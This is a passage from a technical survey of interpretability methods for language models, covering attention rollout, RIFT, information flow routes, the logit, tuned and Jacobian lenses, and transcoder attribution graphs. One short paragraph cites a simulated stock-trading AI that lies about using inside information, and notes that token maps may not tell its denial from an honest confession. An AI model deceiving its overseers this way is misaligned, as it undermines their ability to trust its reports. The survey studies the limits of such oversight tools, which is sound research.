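|---|---|---|
| Raw attention weights | −0.10 | −0.07 |
| Vector sizes | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| Vector sizes, with residual connection and rescaling | −0.08 | −0.17 |
| ALTI | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Value zeroing | 0.26 | 0.31 |

Value zeroing did best, but its rank correlation of about 0.3 leaves most of the ordering unexplained. Accounting for more of the layer didn't reliably help, since adding the residual connection and rescaling to the vector sizes made the agreement worse. Combining raw attention by rollout had worked well in Abnar and Zuidema's small model, but it did no better than random scores on a very similar grammatical task. A method's success on one model is therefore weak evidence that it will work on another.

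### Decoders and the pull of early tokens

Most current language models are decoders, in which each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. Abnar and Zuidema warned that both of their methods would be biased towards the first tokens in such models, and recommended correcting for how many positions each token can attend to.

In the two-token example, information can move from token 1 to token 2 but never back, so token 1's share grows with every layer. With 12 layers instead of two, each with the same attention pattern as before, rollout gives token 2 a score of 0.6¹², or about 0.2%, and token 1 the other 99.8%.

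In *RIFT*, Jin, Dong and Li (2026) tested how badly this affects real models. They ran 576 prompts through three Qwen3 models and one Llama 3.2 model, all with at most 4 billion parameters. Most prompts asked for a letter listed somewhere in the text, and the rest were questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. For each of 12 tokens in a prompt, they substituted a similar token, such as another unused letter, and measured how much the model's preference for the right answer changed.

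Attention flow ranked the tokens exactly from earliest to latest in 383 of the 384 Qwen3 prompts, regardless of the text, even though a token's position had almost no relation to its measured effect. Rollout followed position less rigidly. Its average correlation with the measured effects was 0.32 on the Wikipedia questions and 0.23 on the simplest lookup task, compared with 0.14 and 0.08 for flow. Flow also took about 73 seconds per prompt with the researchers' solver, while rollout took 0.1 milliseconds.

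Jin and colleagues attribute the bias to the number of routes. In a 28-layer model, there are 28 routes to the final position from the token just before it, and about 3 × 10²⁷ from a token 100 places back. Summing over routes lets a huge number of very weak routes outweigh a strong one. Their method, RIFT, scores a token by its single best route. It gives each step a resistance of 1 divided by its weight and finds the route with the lowest total resistance. In the two-token example, the best route from token 1 has a resistance of 1/1 + 1/0.4 = 3.5, and the route from token 2 has 1/0.6 + 1/0.6 ≈ 3.3. So RIFT ranks token 2 slightly above token 1, the reverse of the order from rollout and flow.

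RIFT's correlation with the measured effects was between 0.52 and 0.68. The measurements are noisy, since two different substitutions for the same token agreed at only 0.59 to 0.71. These results are good evidence that attention weights contain causal information that rollout loses, at least for short prompts (307 tokens at most) with one-word answers. The researchers didn't test the position-corrected versions of rollout and flow, which may do better.

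Rollout also did poorly in other tests on decoders. In *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation*, Lan, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested whether it could pick out the words containing the answer when Llama 3.1-8B answered questions about a passage. Rollout scored 0.147, compared with 0.113 for random scores and 0.601 for a method that tracks the strongest attention link in each layer. According to *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models* (2025), rollout maps for small Qwen2, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2 models concentrate on a few unimportant tokens and look similar across different sentences.

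Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, placed an irrelevant story before the passage that answered a question. Rollout came last of ten methods on all four models. A bias toward early tokens would produce this result, because the story always came first. The size of the gap is hard to interpret because the best method's scores reach 5.10, although the published definition should cap them at 1.

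Value zeroing has had mixed results on decoders. In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) noticed that a popular test could favour methods with high average scores, because those methods kept more words in the altered input. They corrected for this and tested Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on five datasets. Keeping the tokens that value zeroing scored highly preserved the output better than keeping randomly scored tokens (0.495 against 0.427 on one model, 0.463 against 0.365 on the other). But removing them was barely more disruptive than removing randomly scored tokens on one model (0.516 against 0.499), and slightly less disruptive on the other (0.766 against 0.779).

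Averaging over heads may be part of the problem. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) found that average attention predicted the effects of removing text poorly for Phi-3.5-mini. They then learned a separate coefficient for each head from about 64,000 forward passes with random parts of the text removed. With these coefficients, attention weights alone predicted the effects on new prompts about as well as running many removals for each prompt. The method takes little compute on a new prompt, but it depends on the interventions used to learn the coefficients.

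### From a ranking to a location

Even a perfect score of this kind would rank the input tokens without identifying which component was responsible, because rollout and flow average over the heads in each layer before tracing any route. In the IOI task, a good map would give "Mary" a high score, but it wouldn't distinguish the Name Mover Heads from the S-Inhibition Heads that direct them. The map also takes the attention weights as given, so it can't show why a head attended to "Mary".

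Some newer methods suggest locations. RIFT also returns the best route. On the lookup tasks, the route in the Qwen3 models jumped from the token holding the answer to the final position at the same layer in 87% of prompts. In the smaller models, this was layer 20 of 28. Jin and colleagues offer this layer as a hypothesis and haven't tested it by intervening. The coefficients that Cohen-Wang and colleagues learned identify heads whose attention is informative across many prompts, but a head can be a good indicator of which text matters without producing the answer.

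The same limit applies to models that write out their reasoning, where an input token may affect the answer through the reasoning text. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) describes Flash-Trace, which follows influence back through these intermediate tokens for a limited number of steps. The method can connect an answer to a sentence of the reasoning, but not to the attention heads or MLP blocks that used the sentence.

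An accurate ranking of tokens can still fail to reveal deception. When the simulated stock trader denies having used inside information, the denial probably depends on the passage describing the trade. An honest confession would depend on that passage too, so a map could highlight the same words in both cases.

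## Information flow routes

Attention rollout averages over the heads in each layer, so it can't show which head moved a piece of information. Ferrando and Voita's (2024) method, information flow routes (IFR), treats each head separately. It traces a prediction back through the model and keeps only the connections that contributed most to each vector along the way. The result is a small graph of tokens, attention heads and MLP blocks, which can be built with one forward pass and no second prompt.

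### The graph

Each node is the residual stream at one token position, recorded twice per layer, once after the attention heads have written to it and again after the MLP block. The edges are the vectors that add up to each node. For the attention step at position i,

x′ᵢ = xᵢ + Σₕ Σⱼ aʰᵢⱼ (xⱼ Wʰ)

Here xᵢ is the stream from the layer below, and the double sum contains one vector for each head h and each source position j up to i. In the sentence about Mary and John, the final "to" is the 14th token, so the 12 heads in one layer of GPT-2 small add 168 vectors. The MLP block then adds a single vector, which IFR does not divide.

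Like attention rollout, information flow routes (IFR) treats the attention weights as fixed, along with the factor that rescales the residual stream. In the indirect object identification (IOI) task, its graph can include the S-Inhibition Heads because they write to the residual stream at the final token, "to", but it has no edge representing their effect on the Name Mover Heads' queries.

This gap is avoidable. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) describes UNPACK, which also works backwards from a single run but traces a head's queries, keys and values separately. On 100 IOI prompts, the S-Inhibition Heads had a median rank of 1 among the attention heads feeding the Name Movers' queries, and 10 among those feeding their keys. This matches what Wang and colleagues found by path patching.

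### Scoring an edge

IFR takes its score from ALTI, the method in which Ferrando and colleagues rate a vector by its closeness to the sum it feeds. If a node y is the sum of vectors z₁ to zₘ, then

proximity(zⱼ, y) = max(‖y‖₁ − ‖zⱼ − y‖₁, 0)

importance(zⱼ, y) = proximity(zⱼ, y) / Σₖ proximity(zₖ, y)

where ‖ ‖₁ adds up the absolute values of a vector's entries. For example, the vectors (4, 0), (0, 3) and (−1, 0) sum to (3, 3), which has a length of 6 by this measure.

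| Vector | Distance from (3, 3) | Proximity | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0) | 1 + 3 = 4 | 2 | 0.4 |
| (0, 3) | 3 + 0 = 3 | 3 | 0.6 |
| (−1, 0) | 4 + 3 = 7 | 0 | 0 |

The longest vector doesn't get the highest score, because it overshoots the sum in its first entry. The third vector points away from the sum and scores zero, even though removing it would change the sum to (4, 3).

The formula compares each vector with the node it feeds and never with the answer. As Chen and colleagues point out, IFR's scores are never negative and do not depend on which output token the researcher asks about. They tested this on control prompts with three different names. IFR gave the third name 7.2% of the credit for predicting that name, and also 7.2% for predicting another name in the prompt. AttnLRP, which traces credit for a chosen token, gave it 54.5% and −4.3%. An IFR map therefore can't separate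 what pushed a model towards a false answer from what pushed it towards the true one.

### Tracing back from the prediction

The trace itself is a short loop:

1. Start with the last residual vector at the position that makes the prediction.
2. Score every vector that feeds it.
3. Keep the edges whose importance is above a threshold τ, and move to the nodes they came from.
4. Do the same at each of those nodes, down to the token embeddings.

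Suppose that in the example above, (4, 0) was already in the stream at "to", (0, 3) came from a head reading "Mary", and (−1, 0) came from a head reading "John". With a threshold of 0.3, the trace continues to both "to" and "Mary" in the layer below. With a threshold of 0.5, it continues only to "Mary" and misses whatever earlier layers had written at "to". Ferrando and Voita used much lower thresholds, between 0.01 and 0.04, because a real node has many more inputs.

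Unlike ALTI and rollout, IFR does not multiply scores from layer to layer. This keeps early tokens from getting inflated scores because a huge number of routes start at them. It also means the threshold applies to one step at a time. With a threshold of 0.04, the trace keeps an edge that supplies 5% of a node even if that node supplied only 5% of the next one.

The importances at each node sum to 1, so a score of 0.3 at one node is not comparable with 0.3 at another. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of methods for finding circuits, therefore had to treat IFR differently. With most methods, it could build a circuit from the highest-scoring edges in the whole model, but with IFR it had to start at the output and repeatedly add the highest-scoring edge connected to the circuit so far.

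### The original validation

Ferrando and Voita compared their routes with two circuits that other researchers had found in GPT-2 small by patching. One was the IOI circuit, and the other was for the greater-than task, in which the model reads "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and should continue with a number above 32. They counted a head as active on a prompt if at least one of its vectors was in the routes, then calculated how often each head was active.

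On IOI, most of the active heads were in the published circuit. Several others, which patching had not identified, were active on nearly every prompt. Ferrando and Voita then ran IFR on contrasting prompts with three different names and subtracted how often each head was active on them. This removed the generic heads, but also the previous-token heads, which copy information from each token to the next and which Wang and colleagues had included in their circuit. On greater-than, the heads known from patching were again among the most active, along with many others. The routes in OPT-125m, which has the same number of layers and heads, looked similar on both tasks.

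This is reasonable evidence that IFR finds relevant heads, but it doesn't show that the routes explain the behaviour. A head can be active through a different connection from the one that matters. Ferrando and Voita also didn't ablate the parts of the model outside the routes to see whether the routes alone could still do the task.

Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), who found the greater-than circuit, had run that kind of test in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* They measured the total probability of valid end years minus that of invalid ones, which was 81.7% for the full model. The figure was still 72.7% when they fed altered prompts to everything outside the circuit, but it fell to −36.6% when they fed altered prompts to the circuit instead. In a similar test of IFR on several tasks, Mueller and colleagues found that its circuits usually beat random ones but did worse than those from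 edge attribution patching.

IFR did better in a test of input tokens. Chen and colleagues blanked out the tokens of 300 sentences in order of score, once from the highest down and once from the lowest up, and measured the gap between the model's predictions in the two runs. The gap was 0.084 for IFR, 0.085 for UNPACK and about zero for a random order. So IFR can rank input tokens by how much they matter for a prediction, at least in GPT-2 small, even though it doesn't account for which token the model is predicting.

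IFR is also fast, taking 5 seconds on 50 IOI examples, compared with the 8 minutes Conmy and colleagues reported for ACDC. Its speed advantage over attribution patching is much smaller because that method also needs only a few passes.

### Patterns in Llama 2

Because IFR needs no contrasting prompt, Ferrando and Voita could apply it to ordinary text. They ran Llama 2-7B on 1,000 sentences from a web corpus and recorded the importance of every head and MLP block at each prediction.

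"Information Flow Routes" classes a head as a previous-token head if, in at least 70% of cases, more than half of its contribution comes from the token just before. Llama 2 has several of these heads, and almost all are by far the most important in their layers. Subword-merging heads are also prominent in the lower layers. They bring information from a word's earlier tokens to its later ones, and contribute almost nothing when a token begins a new word.

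The pattern of importances depended more on the token the model had just read than on the next token. This could make it harder to find a decision about the answer in the maps, because much of what they show is routine processing of the input.

Other heads were specialized by subject. Ferrando and Voita repeated the measurement on computer code, arithmetic and text in Russian, Italian and Spanish. Some heads that were unimportant on general text became important in one of these domains, with different heads for code, addition and non-English text. Addition and subtraction shared most of their important heads, but a few were active for only one operation. Ferrando and Voita found no heads dedicated to a single language.

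As a separate check, Ferrando and Voita examined the weights of some specialized heads to see which output tokens each head tends to promote. Heads that were important for code promoted words such as "Xcode" and "Java", and heads for non-English text promoted words in several languages. The weights are therefore consistent with the specializations found in the activity patterns. Ferrando and Voita suggest that the heads specific to addition or subtraction might be responsible for part of the model's reasoning, but confirming this would require an intervention.

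At the first full stop in a text, the maps also revealed a pattern that nobody would have written a template to find. The attention heads and MLP blocks in most layers added almost nothing to the stream there, and later tokens attended to that full stop much as they attend to the special token that marks the start of a text. This happened even when the full stop did not end a sentence, as in "St. Thomas".

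### The dispute over templates

Ferrando and Voita argue that patching has several disadvantages compared with IFR. Researchers have to write the prompts and contrasting versions by hand, which limits them to studying behaviour that fits a template. Patching also needs a separate forward pass for each component, and self-repair can hide a component's importance. IFR avoids self-repair because it removes nothing, but for the same reason it can't show what the model would do without a component.

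Ferrando and Voita also call patching fragile because its results depend on the template. For example, in the greater-than task, Hanna and colleagues used contrasting prompts in which the first year ended in "01", such as 1701. When Ferrando and Voita ran IFR on these prompts, all the heads that were important for the original prompts were still important. They explain that the model still has to compare numbers, since "00" would be wrong. When they used a year ending in "00" instead, the greater-than heads became less important.

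Hanna and colleagues chose "01" so that the model would still compare years on the altered prompt. A component that normally favours years above 32 will favour years above 01 when it receives that prompt, which makes wrong answers such as 15 more likely. The experiment therefore tests whether the model depends on which year a component carries. A head can be active on both prompts but carry a different year in each, so the IFR result does not contradict the patching result. The same is probably true of the previous-token heads in IOI. They copy something on every prompt, but the copied name helps later heads detect repetition only when a name is repeated.

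The "00" contrast may be confounded by tokenization. Hanna and colleagues excluded years ending in "00" because GPT-2 reads "1700" as one token but splits "1732" into "17" and "32". The greater-than heads attend to the second token, which "1700" lacks under normal tokenization, so they could be less active whether or not the model needs a comparison. The difference in difficulty is also tiny, because a start year of 1701 rules out two of the hundred possible endings and 1700 rules out one.

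Both of Ferrando and Voita's results also came from information flow route (IFR) maps. The results are direct evidence that a contrastive use of IFR depends on the template, but they suggest only by analogy that patching does too.

Defenders of patching can accept that the template changes the result, because patching measures something different when the counterfactual input changes. Mueller and colleagues write that this input "defines the task to a large extent", and their benchmark uses fixed counterfactual inputs for every example.

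This is a good reply when researchers know which difference they want to explain, but it is less convincing when several contrasts seem to test the same question and give different results. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that patching is sensitive to methodological details, so some of the variation may come from the method rather than the question. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend small changes to the prompt when exploring and a wide range of changes when confirming a circuit.

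IFR also needs a contrast to find what is specific to a task. Without one, Ferrando and Voita could not separate the IOI heads from the generic ones. Chen and colleagues had the same problem with UNPACK, which gave first-layer components high scores whether or not a name was repeated. They found that these components were not specific to the task only by comparing matched prompts. IFR can still map a single prediction before researchers choose a contrast, which helps them decide what to test.

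### The LM Transparency Tool

*LM Transparency Tool* (Tufanov, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024) is an open-source interface for exploring these routes. A user enters a sentence, selects a predicted token and sees the graph, and can adjust the threshold. Clicking an attention edge shows which heads were responsible for it, and clicking an MLP block shows the neurons that contributed most. In one example from OPT-125m, the MLP block in layer 10 promotes numbers above 32 when the sentence describes a war that began in 1732.

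The tool supports GPT-2, OPT and Llama 2 models, and its developers tested it on models with up to 30 billion parameters. They propose using it to check whether a model reasons by different routes when it behaves in desired and undesired ways. This comparison would again require two well-matched prompts, because differences in wording alone could change the routes. If the routes still differed, researchers would have to intervene on them to learn whether they caused the undesired behaviour.

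## Reading the residual stream layer by layer

Information flow routes measure how much each component added to a vector, but not what information the vector holds. Researchers study that information with lenses, which turn the residual stream at one layer into a ranking of the tokens in the model's vocabulary. A person can then read the short list of words at the top.

### The logit lens

The logit lens takes the model's output step, in which it rescales the last residual vector and multiplies it by a matrix W_U, and applies it to an earlier layer ℓ:

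logit lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(h_ℓ))

Here h_ℓ is the residual stream at one token position after layer ℓ, and norm is the model's usual rescaling. The result is the prediction the model would make if the remaining layers added nothing. The method comes from *interpreting GPT*, a 2020 blog post about GPT-2. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) calls the predictions from successive layers a prediction trajectory and describes it as tending to converge smoothly on the final output.

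Consider the final "to" in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Wang and colleagues' patching experiments on GPT-2 small suggest what the logit lens should show there (counting layers from 0):

| Layers | What the IOI circuit does | Expected logit lens reading at "to" |
|---|---|---|
| 0–6 | Heads at the second "John" detect the repetition | No clear preference between the names |
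| 7–8 | S-Inhibition Heads bring a pointer to John's position to "to" | Still no clear preference |
| 9–10 | Name Mover Heads copy "Mary" to "to" | "Mary" moves ahead of "John" |
| 10–11 | Negative Name Mover Heads lower the logit for "Mary" | The lead shrinks somewhat |

The pointer is not a name, so multiplying it by W_U should barely change either name's logit. "Mary" therefore becomes readable at about layer 9, after the heads in layers 7 and 8 have determined which name the model will copy.

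### Direct logit attribution

The residual stream is a sum, so researchers can also apply the output step to each term separately. Direct logit attribution multiplies a component's output z by the direction that separates two candidate answers:

attribution = (z / s) · (u_Mary − u_John)

The vectors u are the rows of W_U for the two names, and s is the rescaling factor, which the analyst holds fixed at its value from the actual run. Suppose s is 1, u_Mary is (1, 0) and u_John is (0, 1), so the difference is (1, −1). A head that writes (3, 0) scores 3, and one that writes (0, 1) scores −1. An MLP block that writes (4, 4) scores 0, although its vector is the longest, because it raises both names' logits equally. The scores sum to 2, which is the logit difference.

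Unlike IFR's scores, these attributions can be positive or negative, and they depend on which answers the researcher compares. In the IOI task, the Name Movers get positive scores and the Negative Name Movers get negative ones. With the same value of s, the logit difference that the logit lens gives at layer ℓ is the sum of the attributions up to that layer, so a jump between two layers comes from the components in between.

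Direct attribution measures only what a component contributes directly to the output. The S-Inhibition Heads should score close to zero, because they affect the output through the Name Movers' queries. A high score also doesn't show how much of the logit difference ablating the component would remove.

### The tuned lens

The logit lens assumes that every layer represents a concept in the same direction as the last layer does. In the two-dimensional example, suppose layer ℓ instead represents "Mary" as (0, 1), and later layers swap the two entries. The model will answer "Mary", but the logit lens at layer ℓ will rank "John" first. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) cites evidence that the logit lens favours certain tokens, is unreliable in early layers, and fails entirely on some models, including BLOOM and OPT.

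The tuned lens adds a learned correction for each layer:

tuned lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ))

According to the documentation for *Tuned Lens*, a software package for the method, the correction is necessary because representations may rotate, shift or stretch from layer to layer. Researchers train the correction's matrix A_ℓ and vector b_ℓ to minimize the KL divergence between the lens's prediction and the model's final prediction.

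This makes the tuned lens good at predicting the output early, but it is a drawback for locating a computation because the correction can exploit anything at layer ℓ that correlates with the eventual answer. For instance, if vectors that represent "spider" often precede the answer "8", training can produce a correction that maps "spider" to "8". The lens would then give "8" at a layer where the model had so far computed only "spider".

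### The Jacobian lens

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) at the AI company Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which is based on causal effects. They calculate how a tiny change to the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t would change the final layer's residual stream at that position and at every later position t′. The table of these rates of change is called a Jacobian matrix.

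The Jacobian for a single prompt mixes the model's general tendency to say a word with the particular use it is making of the concept in that text. To isolate the general tendency, Gurnee and colleagues average over positions and over 1,000 prompts that resemble pretraining text:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t over all prompts, all t and all t′ ≥ t

J-lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

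The output is a ranking of the words that, on average across contexts, the activation makes the model more likely to say, immediately or later in the text. In the two-dimensional example, J_ℓ would be the matrix that swaps the two entries, so the J-lens would correctly rank "Mary" first.

The logit lens is the J-lens with J_ℓ set to the identity matrix. Gurnee and colleagues found that the two lenses agree closely in the last several layers, and that the J-lens gives interpretable words in earlier layers where the logit lens does not. They still found the logit lens useful, and more so than the tuned lens, which tended to skip ahead to the output when a prompt required an unstated intermediate step.

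Computing the matrices requires one backward pass for each entry of the final vector, as *anthropic s j lens a research engineer s analysis* explains. Researchers do this only once per model and use the same matrices for every prompt, so a J-lens reading doesn't trace the route that information took in a particular run.

### The readable band

Gurnee and colleagues number layers from 0 to 100 by depth. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, they found the J-lens most informative between about layers 38 and 92. Readings from earlier layers were mostly noise, and those from later layers matched the word the model was about to produce. Between layers 38 and 92, the top word also tended to persist across neighbouring tokens, as an abstract topic would.

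These measurements all use the J-lens, so the lower boundary could come from a failure of the lens rather than a lack of content. To check, Gurnee and colleagues replaced a country's name with a blend of two countries' input vectors and varied the proportions. In early layers, the activation moved gradually between the two countries as the blend changed. From about layer 38, it switched sharply from one to the other. This test doesn't depend on the J-lens, so it is good evidence that processing changes around that depth. It is not good evidence that earlier layers hold nothing readable.

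### Testing whether the model uses the readout

A readable word might only reflect a decision made elsewhere. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares this possibility to a scoreboard, which tracks a game without affecting it. To rule it out, the researchers exchanged one concept for another inside the model. Each token has a J-lens vector, its row of W_U J_ℓ. For two such vectors, placed side by side in a matrix V, the exchange is

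c = V⁺h

h_new = h + V(c_swapped − c)

V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V, and c holds the amounts of the two concepts in h. The rest of the activation stays the same.

In one test, the team asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" ranked highly in the J-lens readout just before the answer, and swapping it for "Rugby" made the model answer "Rugby". The team also built concept vectors without the J-lens and split each into a part made of a few J-lens vectors and a remainder. The J-lens part accounted for only 6–7% of the variance, but swapping it put the new item among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the remainder.

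Exchanges also worked on unstated intermediate steps. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", replacing "spider" with "ant" changed the model's answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such prompts, exchanges produced the intended answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

Swapping the intermediate concepts took effect earlier than swapping the answers, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth. This is evidence against the possibility that the "spider" vector contained some of the answer "8", because both swaps should then work at the same depth.

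The same exchange succeeded less often when the researchers applied it to many kinds of question, such as a country's capital, language and continent. The intended answer came first in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the exchange was twice as strong. Most failures involved concepts that were only weakly present beforehand, especially number words. The model may compute with small numbers in some other way, or the J-lens vectors for number words may not match the model's representation of them.

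### Criticisms and open-model replications

Barez and colleagues point out that the J-lens, like the earlier lenses, works mainly with single tokens. A concept that takes several tokens to express may be missing from the list even if the model represents it.

Errors in the derivatives can also hide information. *r lens making j lens more faithful on early layers* introduces a variant, the R-lens, that treats some nonlinear parts of the network as constant during the backward pass. For "The capital of the country where sushi originated is", the R-lens gave "Japan" at the token "sushi" from layer 2, while the J-lens did not until layer 14. On nearly all the open models tested, ablating the R-lens directions for intermediate concepts also reduced accuracy more than ablating the J-lens directions. Early layers in those models therefore hold readable and useful information, though the smallest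 models showed no R-lens advantage in readability.

Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, identify another source of noise. The J-lens weights every source position equally, although some positions have very noisy gradients. Their J++ lens groups similar activations, computes a Jacobian for each group and learns how to weight them, which mostly discards the bad groups. It also includes the R-lens changes, and it revealed intermediate concepts more reliably than either earlier version.

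The derivative can also end at different layers. *Qwen3-8B Jacobian Lens (jlens)* ends it at the last block, while *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training* had to end it one block earlier to match a published lens. Ending early leaves out some of the processing that prepares the next word. But the output step then applies to a vector that hasn't passed through the last block, which brings back the logit lens's assumption for that block.

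The Olmo project also shows how easily a layer number can be wrong. Recording a block's input instead of its output gave the neighbouring layer's matrix, which had a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the correct one. The mistake produced plausible readings, and only a comparison with the published lens revealed it.

Replications on small models have had mixed results. In *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2*, the J-lens ranked the correct answer below 400th place at each of the first nine layers listed. It ranked the answer in the top nine only at the last layer, where the logit lens ranked it first. The J-lens failed to predict the answer here, but it also averages over later words, so predicting the next one is not quite its purpose. *The Jacobian lens*, which applies the method to Qwen3.5-0.8B, also distinguishes matching the next token from reading intermediate content.

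### When a concept is readable and where the model computed it

The first layer at which a lens detects a concept depends on the lens as well as the model. The J-lens first detected "Japan" at layer 14, but the information may have arrived earlier. Even a perfect lens would show only that the information had reached that token by that layer. An attention head may have copied it from another position, where earlier components computed it.

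A concept can also be readable before the model uses it. In "The athlete Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the R-lens gives "basketball" at "Jordan" from layer 4. The model can't be completing the sentence yet, because a decoder has no access at that position to the later words "plays the sport of". It has recalled a fact about Jordan that it must still select at the end of the sentence.

Sometimes a concept is readable in a model's activations, but the output does not depend on that representation. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and exchanged "Spanish" for "French" in its activations. The model then named the language as French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, answered Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. "Spanish" was about equally readable in all these tasks,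 but the continuation did not depend on the representation the lens had found.

The reverse happened with line lengths. Sonnet 4.5 could continue a text and break its lines at roughly the right width even though no number appeared in the J-lens readings. Swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties did not move the line break. When the prompt asked for the count directly, numbers became readable, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. An empty reading is therefore weak evidence that a model is not using a piece of information.

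Applying a lens to a component's output, rather than to the whole residual stream, gives a more specific location. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) use the J-lens to read what individual neurons add. One neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" both when a prompt asks who wrote the fourth Gospel and when a prompt is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. They test such readings by switching neurons off, and find that making the model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons.

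## Attribution graphs built from learned features

Attribution graphs are meant to show both what information moves through a model and the route it takes. A map over whole attention heads can show that a head moved something from "Mary" to the final "to", but not whether it moved the name or a pointer to its position. Researchers can use a lens to identify a concept in the residual stream, but it doesn't show how the concept got there. The nodes of an attribution graph are learned features. A feature is a pattern in the model's activations that is present on relatively few tokens, and people can often give it a label, such as "Texas" or "about to name a capital".

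*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's version of the method. A companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then the company's lightweight production model. The researchers used the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin", to find out whether the model first works out that the state is Texas.

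### Standing in for the MLP blocks

Because of superposition, the neurons in an MLP block are hard to label, and the block's nonlinear functions also mix the effects of different inputs. A transcoder is a separate network that learns to predict an MLP block's output from its input, using only a few active features at a time. Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones:

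features at layer k: aᵏ = JumpReLU(W_enc xᵏ)

predicted MLP output at layer ℓ = Σ W_dec(k→ℓ) aᵏ, summed over all layers k up to ℓ

JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero. Training minimizes the squared error of the predicted outputs plus a penalty for active features. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token.

The graphs are shorter when features can write to several layers. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders, trained separately for each layer, produced a chain of seven steps, all of them Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder reduced this chain to features in layer 1.

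Unlike the other flow maps, this one requires a lot of computation up front. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder on one H100 data-center chip would take about 210 hours for a 2-billion-parameter model and about 3,800 hours for a 9-billion-parameter model.

A replacement model uses the transcoder in place of every MLP block. For an 18-layer research model, the replacement's top prediction matched the original's on only about 50% of test prompts. The test was fairly hard because it excluded tokens that the original predicted with more than 80% confidence. Barez and colleagues still cite the 50% figure in their review of November 2026.

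### From a prompt to a graph

Errors build up when the transcoder replaces every block, so the researchers build a more exact version for each prompt they study:

1. They run the original model and record its attention patterns and the factors that rescale the residual stream. They then hold both fixed.
2. At each layer and token position, they add an error node containing the difference between the real MLP output and the transcoder's prediction. The corrected replacement now gives exactly the same output as the original. As *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes, this match is guaranteed, because the error nodes absorb whatever the transcoder misses.
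3. They calculate the direct effect of each feature on every later one.
4. They prune the graph, then label and group the features that remain.

The third step is simple because, with attention and rescaling fixed, everything between two features is linear. The strength of the edge from feature s to feature t is

edge = aₛ · (dₛ J eₜ)

Here aₛ is the activation of s, dₛ is the vector it writes, and eₜ is the vector t uses to read the stream. J combines all the routes between them through the residual stream and attention heads. For example, suppose a "Dallas" feature has an activation of 2 and writes (1, 0). A head copies this vector to the final token, scaling it by an attention weight of 0.5 without changing its direction. A "say Austin" feature there reads with (3, 1). The dot product of (1, 0) and (3, 1) is 3, so the edge is 2 × 0.5 × 3 = 3. A cross-layer feature writes at several layers,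 so its edge is a sum of such terms.

Even a short prompt can give millions of edges. To prune them, the researchers take the absolute value of each edge and scale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. If A is the matrix of scaled edges, the total influence along routes of every length is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

By default, pruning keeps the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, which typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges. Like attention rollout, the influence calculation multiplies the weights along each path and adds up the products. Because it uses absolute values, it ranks a feature that opposes the answer as highly as one that supports it, although the edges in the finished graph keep their signs.

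Researchers label features mostly by hand. They read passages in which a feature is active, check which output words it promotes, and group features that seem to play the same role. They can get this wrong. For two-digit addition, Ameisen and colleagues could plot every feature's activity on all 10,000 possible sums. They found that a feature they had labelled "the sum ends in 5" actually detected a number ending in 6 being added to one ending in 9. No such complete check exists for a feature labelled "harmful request" or "deception".

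In the Dallas graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, and these combine with "say a capital" features to promote "Austin". A second route goes from "Dallas" to "Austin" without passing through "Texas". The graph is therefore evidence of both two-step reasoning and a memorized shortcut.

### Checking the graph in the original model

Each edge represents a causal effect in the replacement model, but is only a hypothesis about the original model. To test the Dallas graph, Lindsey and colleagues inhibited groups of features in Haiku itself. Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened "Texas", left "say a capital" largely unchanged, and made the model name other state capitals. When they suppressed the "Texas" features and activated "California" features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

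The answer "Sacramento" is strong evidence for the intermediate step, but some of the other checks were almost certain to pass. During a perturbation, the researchers fix the MLP outputs up to a chosen layer, so direct effects on features before that layer must agree with the graph. They often choose the layer that gives the largest effect, and they often have to push a feature well below zero to change the output. Lindsey and colleagues consider changes in the model's answer the most important validation.

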